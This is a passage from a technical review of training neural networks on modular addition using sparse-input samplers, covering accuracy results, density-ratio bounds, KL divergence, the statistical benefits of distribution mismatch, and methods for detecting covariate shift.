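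The embedding and the loss are not enough without the sparse inputs. In the October 2024 experiments, a network trained on uniform lists of 20 numbers, plus a few lists with unusual averages, had a match accuracy of 0.4 per cent, which is chance level for q = 257.

### Results for longer lists and larger moduli

From the 99.8 per cent of the base case, accuracy declines slowly as the lists grow. For q = 65,536, Saxena and colleagues report:

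| N | Within 0.5% of q | Within 1% of q |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| 128 | 95.7% | 98.4% |

At N = 256, between 90 and 93 per cent of the answers were off by at most 1 per cent of q, depending on the modulus. Training four times longer raised this to about 95 per cent, and a network four times larger reached about 96 per cent. The decline at this length is therefore at least partly due to the training budget.

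The size of the modulus hardly affects these scores. At N = 128, the share of answers within 1 per cent of q stayed between 98.0 and 98.8 per cent for moduli from 1,728 to 10,000,001. Match accuracy, however, falls as the modulus grows. In the October 2024 version, at N = 20, it was 99.9 per cent for q = 257, 98.2 per cent for q = 769 and 57.0 per cent for q = 3,329.

The two measures differ because an exact answer requires an angle error below half the gap between neighbouring numbers. Half the gap is 0.19 per cent of a full turn for q = 257 and 0.015 per cent for q = 3,329. The network has evidently learned to add angles with a small error, which matters more for larger q because the numbers are closer together on the circle.

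Sparse lists got training started in the 2024 experiments, but many of the remaining errors were on lists whose average was unusually high or low. Uniform sampling rarely produces such lists, because the average of many uniform numbers is usually close to (q − 1)/2, and the sparse distribution rarely produces them either. Saxena and colleagues corrected some of these errors by adding a few lists whose averages were spread evenly over almost the whole range that uniform sampling produces. At N = 20 and q = 3,329, the added lists made up only about 0.02 per cent of the training data but raised match accuracy from 31.7 to 57.0 per cent. A similarly small addition raised it from 39.0 to 70.6 per cent at N = 100 and q = 769.

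### Short sums come first

The October 2024 version also reports accuracy during training by number of nonzero entries. With N = 20 and q = 257, the network first became accurate on lists with one nonzero entry, then on lists with two, three and five, and later on lists with ten and twenty. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the network learns simple sums and builds longer ones from them. The order of learning fits this account but does not prove that the network reuses the short sums, because it could also learn each length separately and take longer on the harder ones.

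A more direct measurement is the number of training examples needed to reach a loss below 0.005 and a test accuracy of 90 per cent. With q = 3,329, the numbers in millions were:

| N | Uniform lists | Sparse lists, settings tuned for uniform lists | Sparse lists, settings tuned for sparse lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 7.1 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 12.85 | 2.6 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 51.1 | 8.15 | 1.3 |
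| 18 | never | 9.35 | 1.75 |

Saxena and colleagues describe the growth as exponential for uniform lists and linear for sparse ones. The figures are compatible with this, but five values of N are too few to establish either law. The middle column uses settings chosen to suit uniform training, yet sparse lists still needed only about a sixth as many examples at N = 15. Tuning the settings for sparse lists reduced that number by another factor of six.

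Uniform training succeeds here for N up to 15, even though no group of 14 or fewer entries correlates with the answer. The missing correlation doesn't make learning impossible at these lengths, but the difficulty rises steeply with N. In the earlier version's plots, the outputs of a network trained on uniform lists of ten numbers formed a circle, as they do in successful networks, while those of a network trained on uniform lists of twenty formed a shapeless cloud.

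### Repetition, training length and model settings

Saxena and colleagues found that some repetition of training examples improves accuracy but too much harms it, so they reuse each list about ten times. *Repeated examples help learn arithmetic* reports a stronger effect in related tasks. Small transformers learned greatest common divisors better from a limited set of repeated examples than from unlimited data, and they learned modular multiplication only when the training set was small.

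Networks can learn modular addition from surprisingly few distinct lists. In the October 2024 experiments with N = 20 and q = 257, networks trained on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 sparse lists reached match accuracies of 39.2, 96.7 and 99.2 per cent. With 614 million lists, match accuracy was 99.5 per cent.

When Kikuchi and colleagues trained networks with the sparse method on 10 million lists, they roughly reproduced the original scores, with τ-accuracies of 99.8 to 99.9 per cent at N = 16 and about 94 per cent at N = 128. With 1 million lists, accuracy fell to about 93 per cent at N = 16 and to between 4 and 12 per cent at N = 128. Their results table gives the tolerance as τ = 0.05, but the correct value is probably 0.005, because a network that ignored its input would score 10 per cent at 0.05 and one of these runs scored 3.9 per cent. With 100,000 lists, match accuracy was 11.8 per cent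 at N = 16 and q = 257.

Kikuchi and colleagues passed through each training set ten times in batches of 250. This gave 400,000 parameter updates for 10 million lists, 40,000 for 1 million and 4,000 for 100,000, so the smaller runs had fewer updates as well as fewer distinct lists. Saxena and colleagues achieved 96.7 per cent with 10,000 lists, although with a deeper network, which suggests that the shortage of updates was at least partly responsible for the smaller runs' weaker results. Fixing the number of updates while varying the number of lists would separate the two effects.

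The method can also be sensitive to details of the architecture. Kikuchi and colleagues trained sixteen versions of the network on sparse lists with N = 8 and q = 97, using token embeddings. The versions differed in the following four choices:

- whether layer normalisation came before or after each sublayer
- whether the layers had bias terms, which are constants added to their outputs
- how large the initial parameters were
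- whether training used dropout, which randomly switches off a tenth of the units at each step

Match accuracy ranged from 0.9 to 98.5 per cent, and only three versions exceeded 26 per cent. Removing the bias terms from one network lowered its accuracy from 74.9 to 1.2 per cent, but when dropout was added, accuracy exceeded 97 per cent with or without the bias terms.

Kikuchi and colleagues suggest that training under covariate shift may require a more careful set-up, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence. They used token embeddings, so their experiment omits the circular output that helped most in the ablations by Saxena and colleagues. Repeating the experiment with angular embeddings would show how much the instability affects the method as its inventors recommend it.

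### Do zeros help because the sum wraps less often?

Kikuchi and colleagues say the method works because lists with many zeros have fewer wraps. They calculate that, for large N, the sampler's lists average about two thirds as many wraps as uniform lists. At N = 16 and q = 257, summing over g(n) gives an average of 5.1 wraps, against 8.0 for uniform lists, if we again ignore the rounding.

In earlier attacks on Learning with Errors, networks also apparently learned secrets only from data in which most examples did not wrap around the modulus q. Stevens and colleagues measure the share of training examples that do not wrap, meaning those whose dot product is smaller than q/2 in size. They cite an empirical finding that an attack should succeed when this share is at least 67 per cent.

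However, reducing the average number of wraps by a third seems too little to explain the success of training on sparse lists. At N = 128, a sparse list has 83 nonzero entries on average, so it wraps about as often as a uniform list of 83 numbers, and training on uniform lists had already failed at 18 numbers. The wrap explanation could still hold if training gets started on the few sparse lists that do not wrap at all.

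Saxena and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this reply. They replaced the zeros with another constant c and left the rest of the sampler unchanged. The network learned about as well, and they conclude that the distribution of n matters more than the value of the filler. One of the constants was c = 160 with q = 257. A uniform entry averages 128, so this filler makes the sums larger than uniform sampling does. At N = 16, the average number of wraps is

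$$\frac{10.3 \times 128 + 5.7 \times 160}{257} \approx 8.7$$

which is more than the 8.0 of uniform lists. The shortest sums wrap a great deal too. If fifteen entries are 160 and one entry x is filled, the total is 2,400 + x, which wraps nine or ten times. The answer is x + 87 modulo 257, so the network only has to learn a fixed shift. Such a list is easy even though it wraps more often than a typical uniform list.

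The value of the filler, c, doesn't matter because a change of variables can remove it. Subtracting c from every entry modulo q turns the filler into 0, keeps the other entries uniform, and changes the answer by the constant Nc. On the circle, these changes are fixed rotations of the inputs and the output, which the network's first and last linear layers can absorb. Padding with 160 and padding with 0 are therefore essentially the same learning problem, even though their wrap counts are very different.

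The wrap explanation therefore fails for this method. Both fillers reduce the number of entries that vary from list to list, but only a small filler also reduces the number of wraps. Reducing wraps may still help in other settings. For example, in the attacks on Learning with Errors, sums that do not wrap tend to come from entries that are small compared with q. These entries correspond to points clustered on one side of the circle, so their mean is not zero and they can also correlate with the answer.

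### The correlation that sparse lists create

The covariance calculation in the previous section shows how the network benefits when fewer entries vary. In that calculation, z_1 and Y were the first entry and the answer, each written as a point on the circle, and the average of Y times the conjugate of z_1 equalled the probability that no other entry is filled.

Every sparse list has at least one filled entry, so the only lists that contribute are those in which the first entry is the single filled one. The sampler draws n = 1 with probability g(1) and then places the filled entry first with probability 1/N. The average of Y itself is zero, so the result is

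$$|\mathrm{Cov}(Y, z_1)| = \frac{g(1)}{N} = \frac{1}{C\,N\sqrt{N}} \approx \frac{1}{2N^2}$$

where the approximation uses C ≈ 2√N for large N. A constant filler other than zero changes the angle of this covariance but not its size.

At N = 16 the covariance is 0.0023, and averaging about 180,000 examples reduces the random fluctuation to that size. At N = 128 the covariance is 0.00003, and detecting it for a single entry would take roughly a billion examples. Without information about positions, however, the network applies the same parameters to every entry, so the N small covariances can add up in the gradient and don't have to be detected separately. Their total is g(1), or 0.004 at N = 128, and a batch of 250 contains on average one list whose answer is its single filled number.

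Longer partial sums correlate more strongly with the answer, because they are more likely to include every filled entry. At N = 16, the covariances are:

| Entries in the partial sum | Sparse lists | Uniform lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0023 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0050 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.034 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.096 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.35 | 0 |

The covariance also explains why the sampler draws the number of filled entries first instead of deciding separately whether to fill each entry. If each entry were 0 with probability 0.355 and otherwise uniform, the lists would have the same average number of filled entries as the sparse lists, 10.3 out of 16, and the same average number of wraps. But the covariance for a single entry would be about 0.00000015, roughly 15,000 times smaller than for the sparse lists, because almost no list would have only one or two filled entries.

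Training on such lists would be a good further test. If the average number of wraps is what matters, they should work about as well as the lists of Saxena and colleagues. The covariance calculation predicts that they would be far less useful, but it describes only the simplest signals in the data. The successful uniform runs at N = 15 show that networks can sometimes exploit more complicated ones.

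### Other tasks

The same sampler also helps with parity, the case q = 2. Saxena and colleagues tested it on three further tasks. In copying, the network must reproduce its input. In selective copying, the input has 16 nonzero entries among zeros, and the network must reproduce only those. In associative recall, the network reads key-value pairs and must retrieve the value for a given key. Training on a wider range of problem lengths improved accuracy across the tasks.

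The covariance explanation probably does not extend to copying, because each output depends on a single input and uniform inputs already give a clear signal. The benefit may come from training on short problems, where matching each output to its input is easier.

The results for adding polynomials suggest something similar. Saxena and colleagues gave the network two polynomials and asked for the coefficients of their sum modulo 3,329, counting an answer as correct if every coefficient was off by no more than 1 per cent of the modulus. With polynomials of degree up to 128, the network got 99.2 per cent right after training with the sparse sampler and none right after standard training. Each coefficient of the answer is the sum of only two numbers, a task small enough to memorise, so the difficulty lies in matching each coefficient with the corresponding one in the other polynomial. The sampler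 evidently helps with that too.

The method also works for some functions that treat the entries unequally. For example, a network learned the square of the sum plus the first entry, modulo 257, with a match accuracy of 90.3 per cent for lists of 20 numbers. For this task, the network needs information about positions to tell the first entry from the others.

Modular multiplication and scalar products (the sum of the products of matching entries in two lists) worked less well, and accuracy declined as N and q grew. The angular embedding may partly explain the result for multiplication. Neighbouring numbers are close together on the circle, so a small error in one input causes only a small error in a sum. In a product modulo q, however, changing one factor by 1 changes the answer by the product of the other factors, which can move it anywhere on the circle.

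On a noise-free version of Learning with Errors with lists of 64 numbers and q = 257, a network trained with plain squared error learned a secret with three ones but failed to learn one with six. Adding the penalty near the centre enabled it to learn the secret with six ones. Gaussian elimination also solves the noise-free problem, so the experiment tests the training method and does not demonstrate an attack on real encryption.

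## What the mismatch costs on test inputs

Training on sparse lists gives a network correlations it can learn from, but most of those lists look unlike the test lists. Kikuchi and colleagues argue that this mismatch adds to the test error and support this with a theorem.

### A lower bound on the gap

Their Proposition 1 concerns zero-free lists, in which no entry is 0. Suppose a network's average loss on uniformly chosen zero-free lists is at least ε, while its population risk under the training distribution is at most δ. If the loss is never negative, then

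$$R_{te}(f) - R_{tr}(f) \;\ge\; \varepsilon\left(1-\frac{1}{q}\right)^N - \delta$$

Each entry of a uniform test list differs from 0 with probability 1 − 1/q, so the list is zero-free with probability (1 − 1/q)^N. Zero-free lists therefore contribute at least ε(1 − 1/q)^N to the test risk, and the other lists cannot lower it. Subtracting the training risk, which is at most δ, completes the proof.

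The factor (1 − 1/q)^N is 0.93 for N = 8 and q = 113, and 0.75 for N = 32 and q = 113. It shrinks when the lists are long compared with the modulus, and is 0.14 for N = 32 and q = 17. For the parity of 16 entries it is 0.000015, because the only zero-free list is all ones. When the factor is close to 1, the gap is at least about ε − δ. Kikuchi and colleagues conclude that any non-trivial error on zero-free lists becomes an "irreducible test-time gap".

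This conclusion doesn't follow. The proof uses the training distribution only through δ, so the inequality holds for every training distribution, including the uniform one, where the gap is zero. The proposition assumes an error on zero-free lists and does not show that sparse training causes one. To show that, we need to know how large ε can be when the training risk is δ, which depends on how often the sampler produces zero-free lists.

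### The density ratio is bounded

The sampler fills all N positions with probability g(N) = 1/C_N, where C_N is the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. In that case it draws the list exactly as the uniform test distribution does. Every list x therefore has a training probability of at least P_te(x)/C_N, which means that the density ratio satisfies

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{te}(x)}{P_{tr}(x)} \;\le\; C_N = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

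Lists without zeros have exactly this ratio, because the sampler can produce them only by filling every position. Lists with zeros have lower ratios. With N = 4 and q = 7, for example, the ratio is 2.78 for the list 5, 6, 2, 4 and 0.34 for the list 5, 0, 0, 4.

The bound C_N is 6.7 at N = 16, 14.6 at N = 64 and 21.2 at N = 128, growing roughly as 2√N. The test risk is at most C_N times the population training risk, by the risk identity from the first section. The gap between the two is therefore at most (C_N − 1) times the training risk, and vanishes as the training risk goes to zero.

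The same calculation limits ε. Zero-free lists make up a share (1 − 1/q)^N/C_N of the training distribution, so if the average loss on them is ε, the training risk is at least ε(1 − 1/q)^N/C_N. For N = 8 and q = 113, C_N is 4.37. No network can then have both ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, because a loss of 0.5 on zero-free lists would make the training risk at least 0.107. The gap of 0.46 that Proposition 1 gives for those values therefore applies to no network. If the training risk is 0.01, ε is at most 0.047, and the proposition guarantees a gap of no more than 0.034.

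If δ is the loss on the finite training set, δ can be small while ε is large, because the network can memorise those examples. This is ordinary overfitting rather than an effect of covariate shift, since it can also happen under uniform training.

The bound depends on the sampler filling every position fairly often. If the sampler instead filled or skipped each entry independently, as in the comparison at N = 16 in the previous section, the density ratio on zero-free lists would be about 1,100 rather than 6.7.

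Even with a ratio of 21, the training score can be misleading. With N = 128 and q = 974,269, a network that failed on every zero-free list and answered all the others correctly would have an error rate of 4.7 per cent on fresh training lists and nearly 100 per cent on uniform lists. To guarantee a test error below 1 per cent at this length, the error rate under the training distribution must be below about 0.05 per cent.

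### The cost in examples and training time

The full lists in a sparse training set are themselves a uniform sample, so a learner could discard all the other lists and train only on the full ones. It would then need C_N times as many examples as a learner with uniform data, or about 21 times as many at N = 128. This is an upper limit on the extra data the mismatch requires. In practice a network should need fewer examples, because lists with a few empty positions are also informative about full ones. At N = 128 only 4.7 per cent of draws are full, but 29 per cent have at least 115 filled positions.

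More training reduces the error. When Kikuchi and colleagues increased the number of sparse training lists from 100,000 to 1 million, using angular embeddings and q = 97, match accuracy rose from 32.2 to 92.6 per cent at N = 16 and from 0.9 to 58.7 per cent at N = 64. The larger runs also had more parameter updates.

Saxena and colleagues report a comparison that helps to separate the effect of more lists from that of more updates. All their runs process 100 million examples, in 400,000 updates, but use training sets of different sizes. For N = 128 and q = 257, the τ-accuracies at τ = 0.005 were:

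| Distinct lists | Full lists among them (calculated) | Passes through the set | τ-accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4,700 | 1,000 | 86.1% |
| 1 million | 47,000 | 100 | 92.7% |
| 10 million | 471,000 | 10 | 96.1% |
| 100 million | 4.7 million | 1 | 91.5% |

Training on a million distinct lists gave 92.7 per cent here, whereas Kikuchi and colleagues obtained 5.0 per cent with the same number of lists and only 40,000 updates. The two set-ups differ in details such as the learning-rate schedule, but their results at 10 million lists and 400,000 updates were close, at 96.1 and 93.9 per cent. The 5.0 per cent result therefore seems to come mainly from too little training. A shortage of distinct full lists probably matters less, though the drop to 86.1 per cent with 4,700 of them suggests it has some effect.

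At N = 128, a batch of 250 contains about 12 full lists, so with few updates the network trains on few examples of the lengths that dominate the test. Uniform training would supply 250 full lists per batch, but it fails at these lengths for the computational reasons already described. The mismatch therefore increases the data and training time needed, but plain uniform training is worse for this task.

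### What the KL divergence measures

Saxena and colleagues describe the mismatch with a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, but swapping them generally changes its value. The reported figures match D(P_tr‖P_te), which averages over training inputs. For the sparse method with q = 257, they are 25.2 at N = 16, 49.8 at N = 32, 98.1 at N = 64 and 193.7 at N = 128.

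These numbers are large because the sampler sets many entries to zero. At N = 16 the published figure corresponds to an average of about six zeros per list. Under uniform sampling a given entry is 0 with probability 1/257, so each zero adds ln 257, or about 5.5, for a total of 33.5. The zeros can fall in many different positions and their number varies, which takes off about 8.3 and leaves 25.2. (This reproduces the published value if the number of nonzero entries can be anything from 0 to N. The sampler as described never draws an empty list, and its divergence is about 23.)

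Saxena and colleagues conclude that training needs a "Goldilocks" divergence, neither too low nor too high. At each length N, they compared a uniform sampler, a sparse one, and one we can call flat, which makes every number of filled entries equally likely. Uniform training has a divergence of zero and reached 1.2 to 1.3 per cent accuracy. The flat sampler's divergence was higher than the sparse one's, at 35.4 for N = 16 and 289.5 for N = 128. Its accuracy was slightly lower than the sparse sampler's at every length, and fell from 99.7 to 92.7 per cent as N grew.

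The ranking holds within each length, but other results from the same paper suggest that the divergence does not determine accuracy. When q rises from 257 to 974,269, each zero adds 13.8 instead of 5.5, and the divergence at N = 16 triples to about 75, but accuracy only falls from 99.8 to 99.7 per cent. The sparse method at N = 64 and the flat sampler at N = 32 both scored 98.9 per cent, although their divergences were 98.1 and 71.5.

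The reverse divergence, D(P_te‖P_tr), is more relevant to test error than the forward divergence, which is dominated by inputs that are common in training and rare in the test. Those inputs take up training time, but mistakes on them hardly affect the test score. The reverse divergence is the average of ln w(x) over test inputs, so for the sparse method it is at most ln C_N, which is 1.9 at N = 16 and 3.1 at N = 128. It becomes large when typical test inputs are rare in training, and infinite when the training distribution cannot produce some of them.

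The table compares four training distributions for N = 16 and q = 257, with values calculated from the definitions. The last distribution is uniform sampling restricted to lists that contain at least one 0.

| Training distribution | D(P_tr‖P_te) | D(P_te‖P_tr) | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse method | 23 | at most 1.9 | 6.7 |
| Flat sampler | 32 | at most 2.8 | 16 |
| Each entry 0 with probability 0.355, otherwise uniform | 21 | 6.7 | 1,100 |
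| Uniform lists with at least one 0 | 2.8 | infinite | infinite |

The last distribution has by far the lowest forward divergence, but it never produces lists without zeros, which make up 94 per cent of the test. The third has nearly the same forward divergence as the sparse method, but it produces far fewer lists without zeros and, as the previous section showed, gives a far weaker signal. Aiming for a particular forward divergence would therefore be a poor way to choose a sampler.

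Two other quantities account for the published results more directly: the share of short sums, which must be large enough to give the gradient a usable signal, and the share of full lists, which must be large enough to keep the density ratio small. Uniform sampling produces almost no short sums. At N = 128, the flat sampler produces more single-number lists than the sparse method (0.8 against 0.4 per cent) but fewer full lists (0.8 against 4.7 per cent), which would explain its lower accuracy. This remains a hypothesis because the results cover only three samplers per length.

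### When a mismatch saves examples

A mismatch can also help for purely statistical reasons, even when the learner would have no trouble with data from the test distribution. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Shift is Good*, study this effect by assuming that the test consists of several unrelated parts and that learning one part doesn't help with any other. (Medvedev is also the first author of the paper on positive distribution shift discussed earlier, which concerns computational gains.)

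Their main example is an exam with 90 per cent European history and 10 per cent Chinese history. Suppose the error on each topic is 1/m after m practice questions on it. If a student has n questions in total and spends a share s of them on European history, the expected error is

$$L(s) = \frac{0.9}{s\,n} + \frac{0.1}{(1-s)\,n}$$

Matching the exam means s = 0.9, and each topic then contributes 1/n, for a total of 2/n. But the Chinese questions take up only a tenth of the budget, so moving a few questions to that topic lowers its error by more than it raises the other. The minimum occurs where the derivative is zero:

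$$\frac{0.9}{s^2} = \frac{0.1}{(1-s)^2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{s}{1-s} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9}{0.1}} = 3$$

The best share is therefore 75 per cent European and 25 per cent Chinese history, with an error of 1.2/n + 0.4/n = 1.6/n, a fifth less than before. When errors fall as 1/m, the best training shares are proportional to the square roots of the test shares. When errors fall as 1/m^a, they are proportional to the test shares raised to the power 1/(1 + a). For a = 1/2 this gives shares of 81 and 19 per cent, and the error drops by only about 3 per cent.

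We can apply the same formula to modular addition by treating zero-free lists and lists with zeros as the two topics. For N = 16 and q = 257, their test shares are 94 and 6 per cent, so the best training shares would be 80 and 20 per cent. The sparse method uses zero-free lists for only about 14 per cent of its training. Under the formula this would give an error of 6.7/n, more than three times the 2/n of uniform training. The statistical effect alone would therefore make sparse lists hurt, so it can't explain why they help. Learning short sums apparently helps the network learn long ones, which the formula doesn't account for.

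Medvedev and colleagues consider one kind of transfer between parts, in which examples from every part reduce a shared error. This error depends only on the total number of examples, so it does not change the best proportions. Sparse lists need a stronger kind of transfer, in which an example with few filled entries is more useful early in training than a full one.

When errors follow power laws with the same exponent, as in the exam, better proportions reduce the test error by a constant factor but do not change the rate at which it falls. Memorisation is different because one example of a fact is enough and further copies add nothing. Suppose 90 per cent of test questions are about one fact and 10 per cent are about another, and the learner sees ten examples. If the examples are drawn in the same proportions, the chance that the rarer fact never appears is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent, and the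 expected error is 3.5 per cent. Sampling the two facts equally reduces this error to 0.1 per cent.

For a large collection of facts whose frequencies fall as a power of their rank, the best proportions also make the error fall faster as the training set size n grows. For example, if the kth most common fact has a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.5, the error falls as 1/n^(1/2) instead of 1/n^(1/3).

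Medvedev and colleagues tested this idea on a transformer with about 50 million parameters. Each test problem applied a chain of 10 to 50 "skills" to a digit, where a skill was a random function from digits to digits and some skills were much more common than others. One training set contained only problems like those in the test. The other contained 70 per cent such problems and 30 per cent single-skill problems in which all skills were equally frequent. Training on the mixture took less than half as many tokens to reach a given error. For chains of ten skills, it reached an error of 6.5 per cent after 1.7 billion tokens instead of 4.1 billion. The mixture contained more examples of rare skills but also much shorter problems, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of making rare skills more frequent.

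They also prove that with three or more unrelated parts, for almost every choice of test proportions, some mismatched training proportions are better than matched ones. The exceptions are a set of test proportions with zero probability under random choice, and the trivial case in which no part's error depends on the amount of data. The theorem does not give the size of the improvement, which may be small, as the exam with a = 1/2 shows. A particular mismatch may still do harm.

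### Evidence from regression and classification

Earlier work found similar gains without dividing the test into parts. *Mismatched training and test distributions can outperform matched ones* (González and Abu-Mostafa, 2015) reports the main result, and *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning* (González, 2015) gives the details. González compared 31 distributions on the interval from −1 to 1, using each for both training and testing. For every pair, he ran a simple classifier on 1,000 random target functions with 100 data sets each. Without averaging over targets, a training distribution could give the best results just by concentrating on the places where one particular function changes.

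For 14 per cent of the pairs, training on a different distribution gave a lower test error in most runs than training on the test distribution itself. In a similar experiment on regression, where the output is a number, this happened for 30 per cent of the pairs with 100 training examples and about 20 per cent with 500 to 3,000. An arbitrary mismatch was therefore more likely to raise the test error than to lower it.

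The gains can also be tiny. In one regression example, the test inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and cut off at −1 and 1. Training on uniform inputs between −0.97 and 0.97 gave an expected squared error of 1.0429 times the noise variance, compared with 1.0440 for matched training. Noise contributes 1 to both figures, so the mismatch removed about 2.5 per cent of the avoidable error. The mismatch helped even though about 0.3 per cent of test inputs lie outside the training range, where the density ratio is infinite. Data from most of the interval determined the function everywhere because the target was a combination of 21 fixed waves and the model could fit only such combinations, a kind of restriction that transformers don't have.

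González calls the best training distribution for a given test distribution its dual distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* calculates dual distributions for kernel regression, which also describes certain very wide neural networks. The theory gives a formula for the expected test error, so gradient descent can adjust the probability of each training input to minimise that error.

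In one experiment on telling handwritten 8s from 9s, every image was equally likely to appear at test time. The best training distribution for 30 examples favoured typical-looking digits and gave a lower error than uniform sampling. With more examples, the same distribution could do worse than uniform sampling, and the distributions optimised for larger training sets were flatter, so the benefit of a mismatch may depend on the number of training examples. This way of choosing training data also requires knowing the test distribution exactly, and the results apply to neural networks only when they behave like kernel regression.

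In a linear example from the same paper, restricting the training inputs causes an error that more data cannot remove. The target depends on 60 of 120 input coordinates, but almost all of its variation comes from the first 40. If the training inputs vary only in those 40, the model learns faster from small samples but can never learn how the target depends on the other 20. By the paper's formula, this leaves an error of about 0.5 per cent of the target's variance. Restricting training to 30 coordinates would leave about 25 per cent.

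The arithmetic counterpart would be a sampler that always set the same positions to zero, so the model couldn't learn from the training data how those entries affect the sum. The sparse method avoids this by shuffling the zeros and filling every position in a fixed share of its lists.

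## How to tell whether the mismatch causes the errors

A network trained on sparse lists may fail on uniform ones because the two distributions differ, which is an obvious explanation. It could also fail because it never learned to answer its training examples, or because it memorised them without learning anything that carries over to new sparse lists.

### Comparing three losses

An experimenter can separate these cases by measuring the loss on the training set (R_set), on fresh inputs from the training distribution (R_tr) and on test inputs (R_te). The gap between training set and test has two parts:

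$$R_{te} - R_{set} = (R_{tr} - R_{set}) + (R_{te} - R_{tr})$$

The difference R_tr − R_set measures overfitting, because both losses refer to the same distribution. The difference R_te − R_tr measures how much worse the network does when the distribution changes. Neither is very informative if R_set is no better than guessing, because the network has then failed to learn.

The error rates in this table are invented. They describe three networks with N = 32 and q = 257, for which a random guess is wrong 99.6 per cent of the time.

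| Invented network | Training set | Fresh inputs from the training distribution | Uniform test lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained on uniform lists | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| B, trained on 2,000 sparse lists | 1% | 60% | 88% |
| C, trained on a million sparse lists | 7% | 9% | 30% |

Network A never started to learn. Kikuchi and colleagues describe this problem, saying that without a bias towards easier inputs, even the training loss fails to fall within practical computing budgets. Network B mainly overfitted. Overfitting accounts for 59 of the 87 points between its training-set and test errors, so it needs more distinct lists before anyone adjusts the sampler. For network C, overfitting accounts for 2 points and the change of distribution for 21.

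Accuracy is worth recording alongside the loss, because a loss near the guessing level can be misleading. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) study sums of two numbers modulo a prime p, using cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy depends on the probability the network gives to the right answer, so a network can rank every right answer first by a tiny margin and still have almost the same loss as a random guesser. They prove that a wide network with one hidden layer, a specially constructed starting point and updates of fixed length can stay within 0.0201 of the guessing loss while it answers every training pair correctly and its accuracy on unseen pairs rises from zero to 100 per cent.

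### Breaking accuracy down by type of input

Sorting network C's errors by the number of filled entries shows where they occur. The shares below follow from the sampler, and the error rates are again invented.

| Filled entries | Share of sparse lists | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 33% | 1% |
| 17–24 | 23% | 4% |
| 25–31 | 34% | 14% |
| 32 | 10% | 30% |

The weighted average is 9 per cent, as in the previous table. Full lists make up only a tenth of the sparse distribution, so their 30 per cent error rate adds 3 points to the average. Every uniform test list is full, so the test error is 30 per cent.

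The breakdown shows where the errors occur, but not whether the mismatch causes them. Longer sums are harder to learn regardless of how often they appear in training, so network C might do just as badly on full lists even if it had trained on many more of them.

Natural ways to sort ordinary addition problems are by the length of the numbers and by the longest carry chain, which is the number of consecutive columns a carry passes through. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy by both at once. Accuracy was 97.7 to 99.6 per cent for two-digit numbers and lower for four and six digits, but among numbers of the same length it did not fall steadily as carry chains grew. Only long numbers can have long carry chains, so sorting by carries alone could make an effect of length look like an effect of carries.

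A breakdown can also show where the training data end. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) trained language models on 50,000 additions with a limited range of number lengths and tested them on numbers up to four digits longer. Accuracy dropped sharply as the numbers grew beyond the trained lengths, where the density ratio is infinite.

If you compare groups on enough properties, the model will appear to do badly on some group by chance. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore proposes a formal procedure that first tests for subgroups on which the model's performance declines by more than a chosen tolerance, then tests whether a shift in the inputs or in the outcomes explains the decline.

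### Detecting a shift from the inputs alone

Outside arithmetic, researchers may not have correct answers for the test inputs. Without them, they can't make the three-loss comparison, but they can still compare the test inputs with the training inputs. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tested several ways to do this on images. One is to train a classifier on half of each sample to tell training inputs from test inputs, then check whether it does better than chance on the other half.

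For sparse and uniform lists with N = 16 and q = 257, the best possible classifier labels a list "uniform" if it contains no zeros and "sparse" otherwise. It is right for 94 per cent of uniform lists and 86 per cent of sparse ones, or 90 per cent overall. On 20 held-out lists it would typically get 18 right, and the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is 0.0002.

Two-sample tests compare the samples without training a classifier. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of one variable at a time, so it can miss shifts in how variables combine. For example, if a list repeats one random number in every position, each position still looks uniform on its own. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all variables together by checking whether pairs of inputs from the same sample are more alike than pairs from different samples. In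 the experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, such tests worked best on the outputs of an already trained image classifier.

A classifier that separates the samples also yields an estimate of the density ratio. If the two samples are equally large and p(x) is the probability that x came from the test sample, Bayes' rule gives

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}$$

For a zero-free list in the example, p(x) is 0.87 and the ratio is 6.7, the value that the sampler's formula gives.

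The classifier's accuracy also limits how much the shift can raise a network's error rate. If the best possible classifier has accuracy a, no event can differ in probability between the two distributions by more than 2a − 1, which *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses as a measure of the shift. For the sparse and uniform lists this limit is 0.8, so a network's error rates on them can differ by up to 80 percentage points, but they can also be equal.

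Chen and Xia bound the test error by the training error plus estimates of the covariate and concept shifts. Their bound is larger for networks whose output can change quickly with the input, so it is probably too loose to be useful for modular addition, where the answer depends on every entry.

### Why a detected shift may be harmless

The risk identity explains why detection alone can't settle whether a shift does harm. The density ratio averages to 1 over the training distribution, so as long as it is finite everywhere,

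$$R_{te} - R_{tr} = \mathbb{E}_{tr}[wL] - \mathbb{E}_{tr}[w]\,\mathbb{E}_{tr}[L] = \mathrm{Cov}_{tr}(w, L)$$

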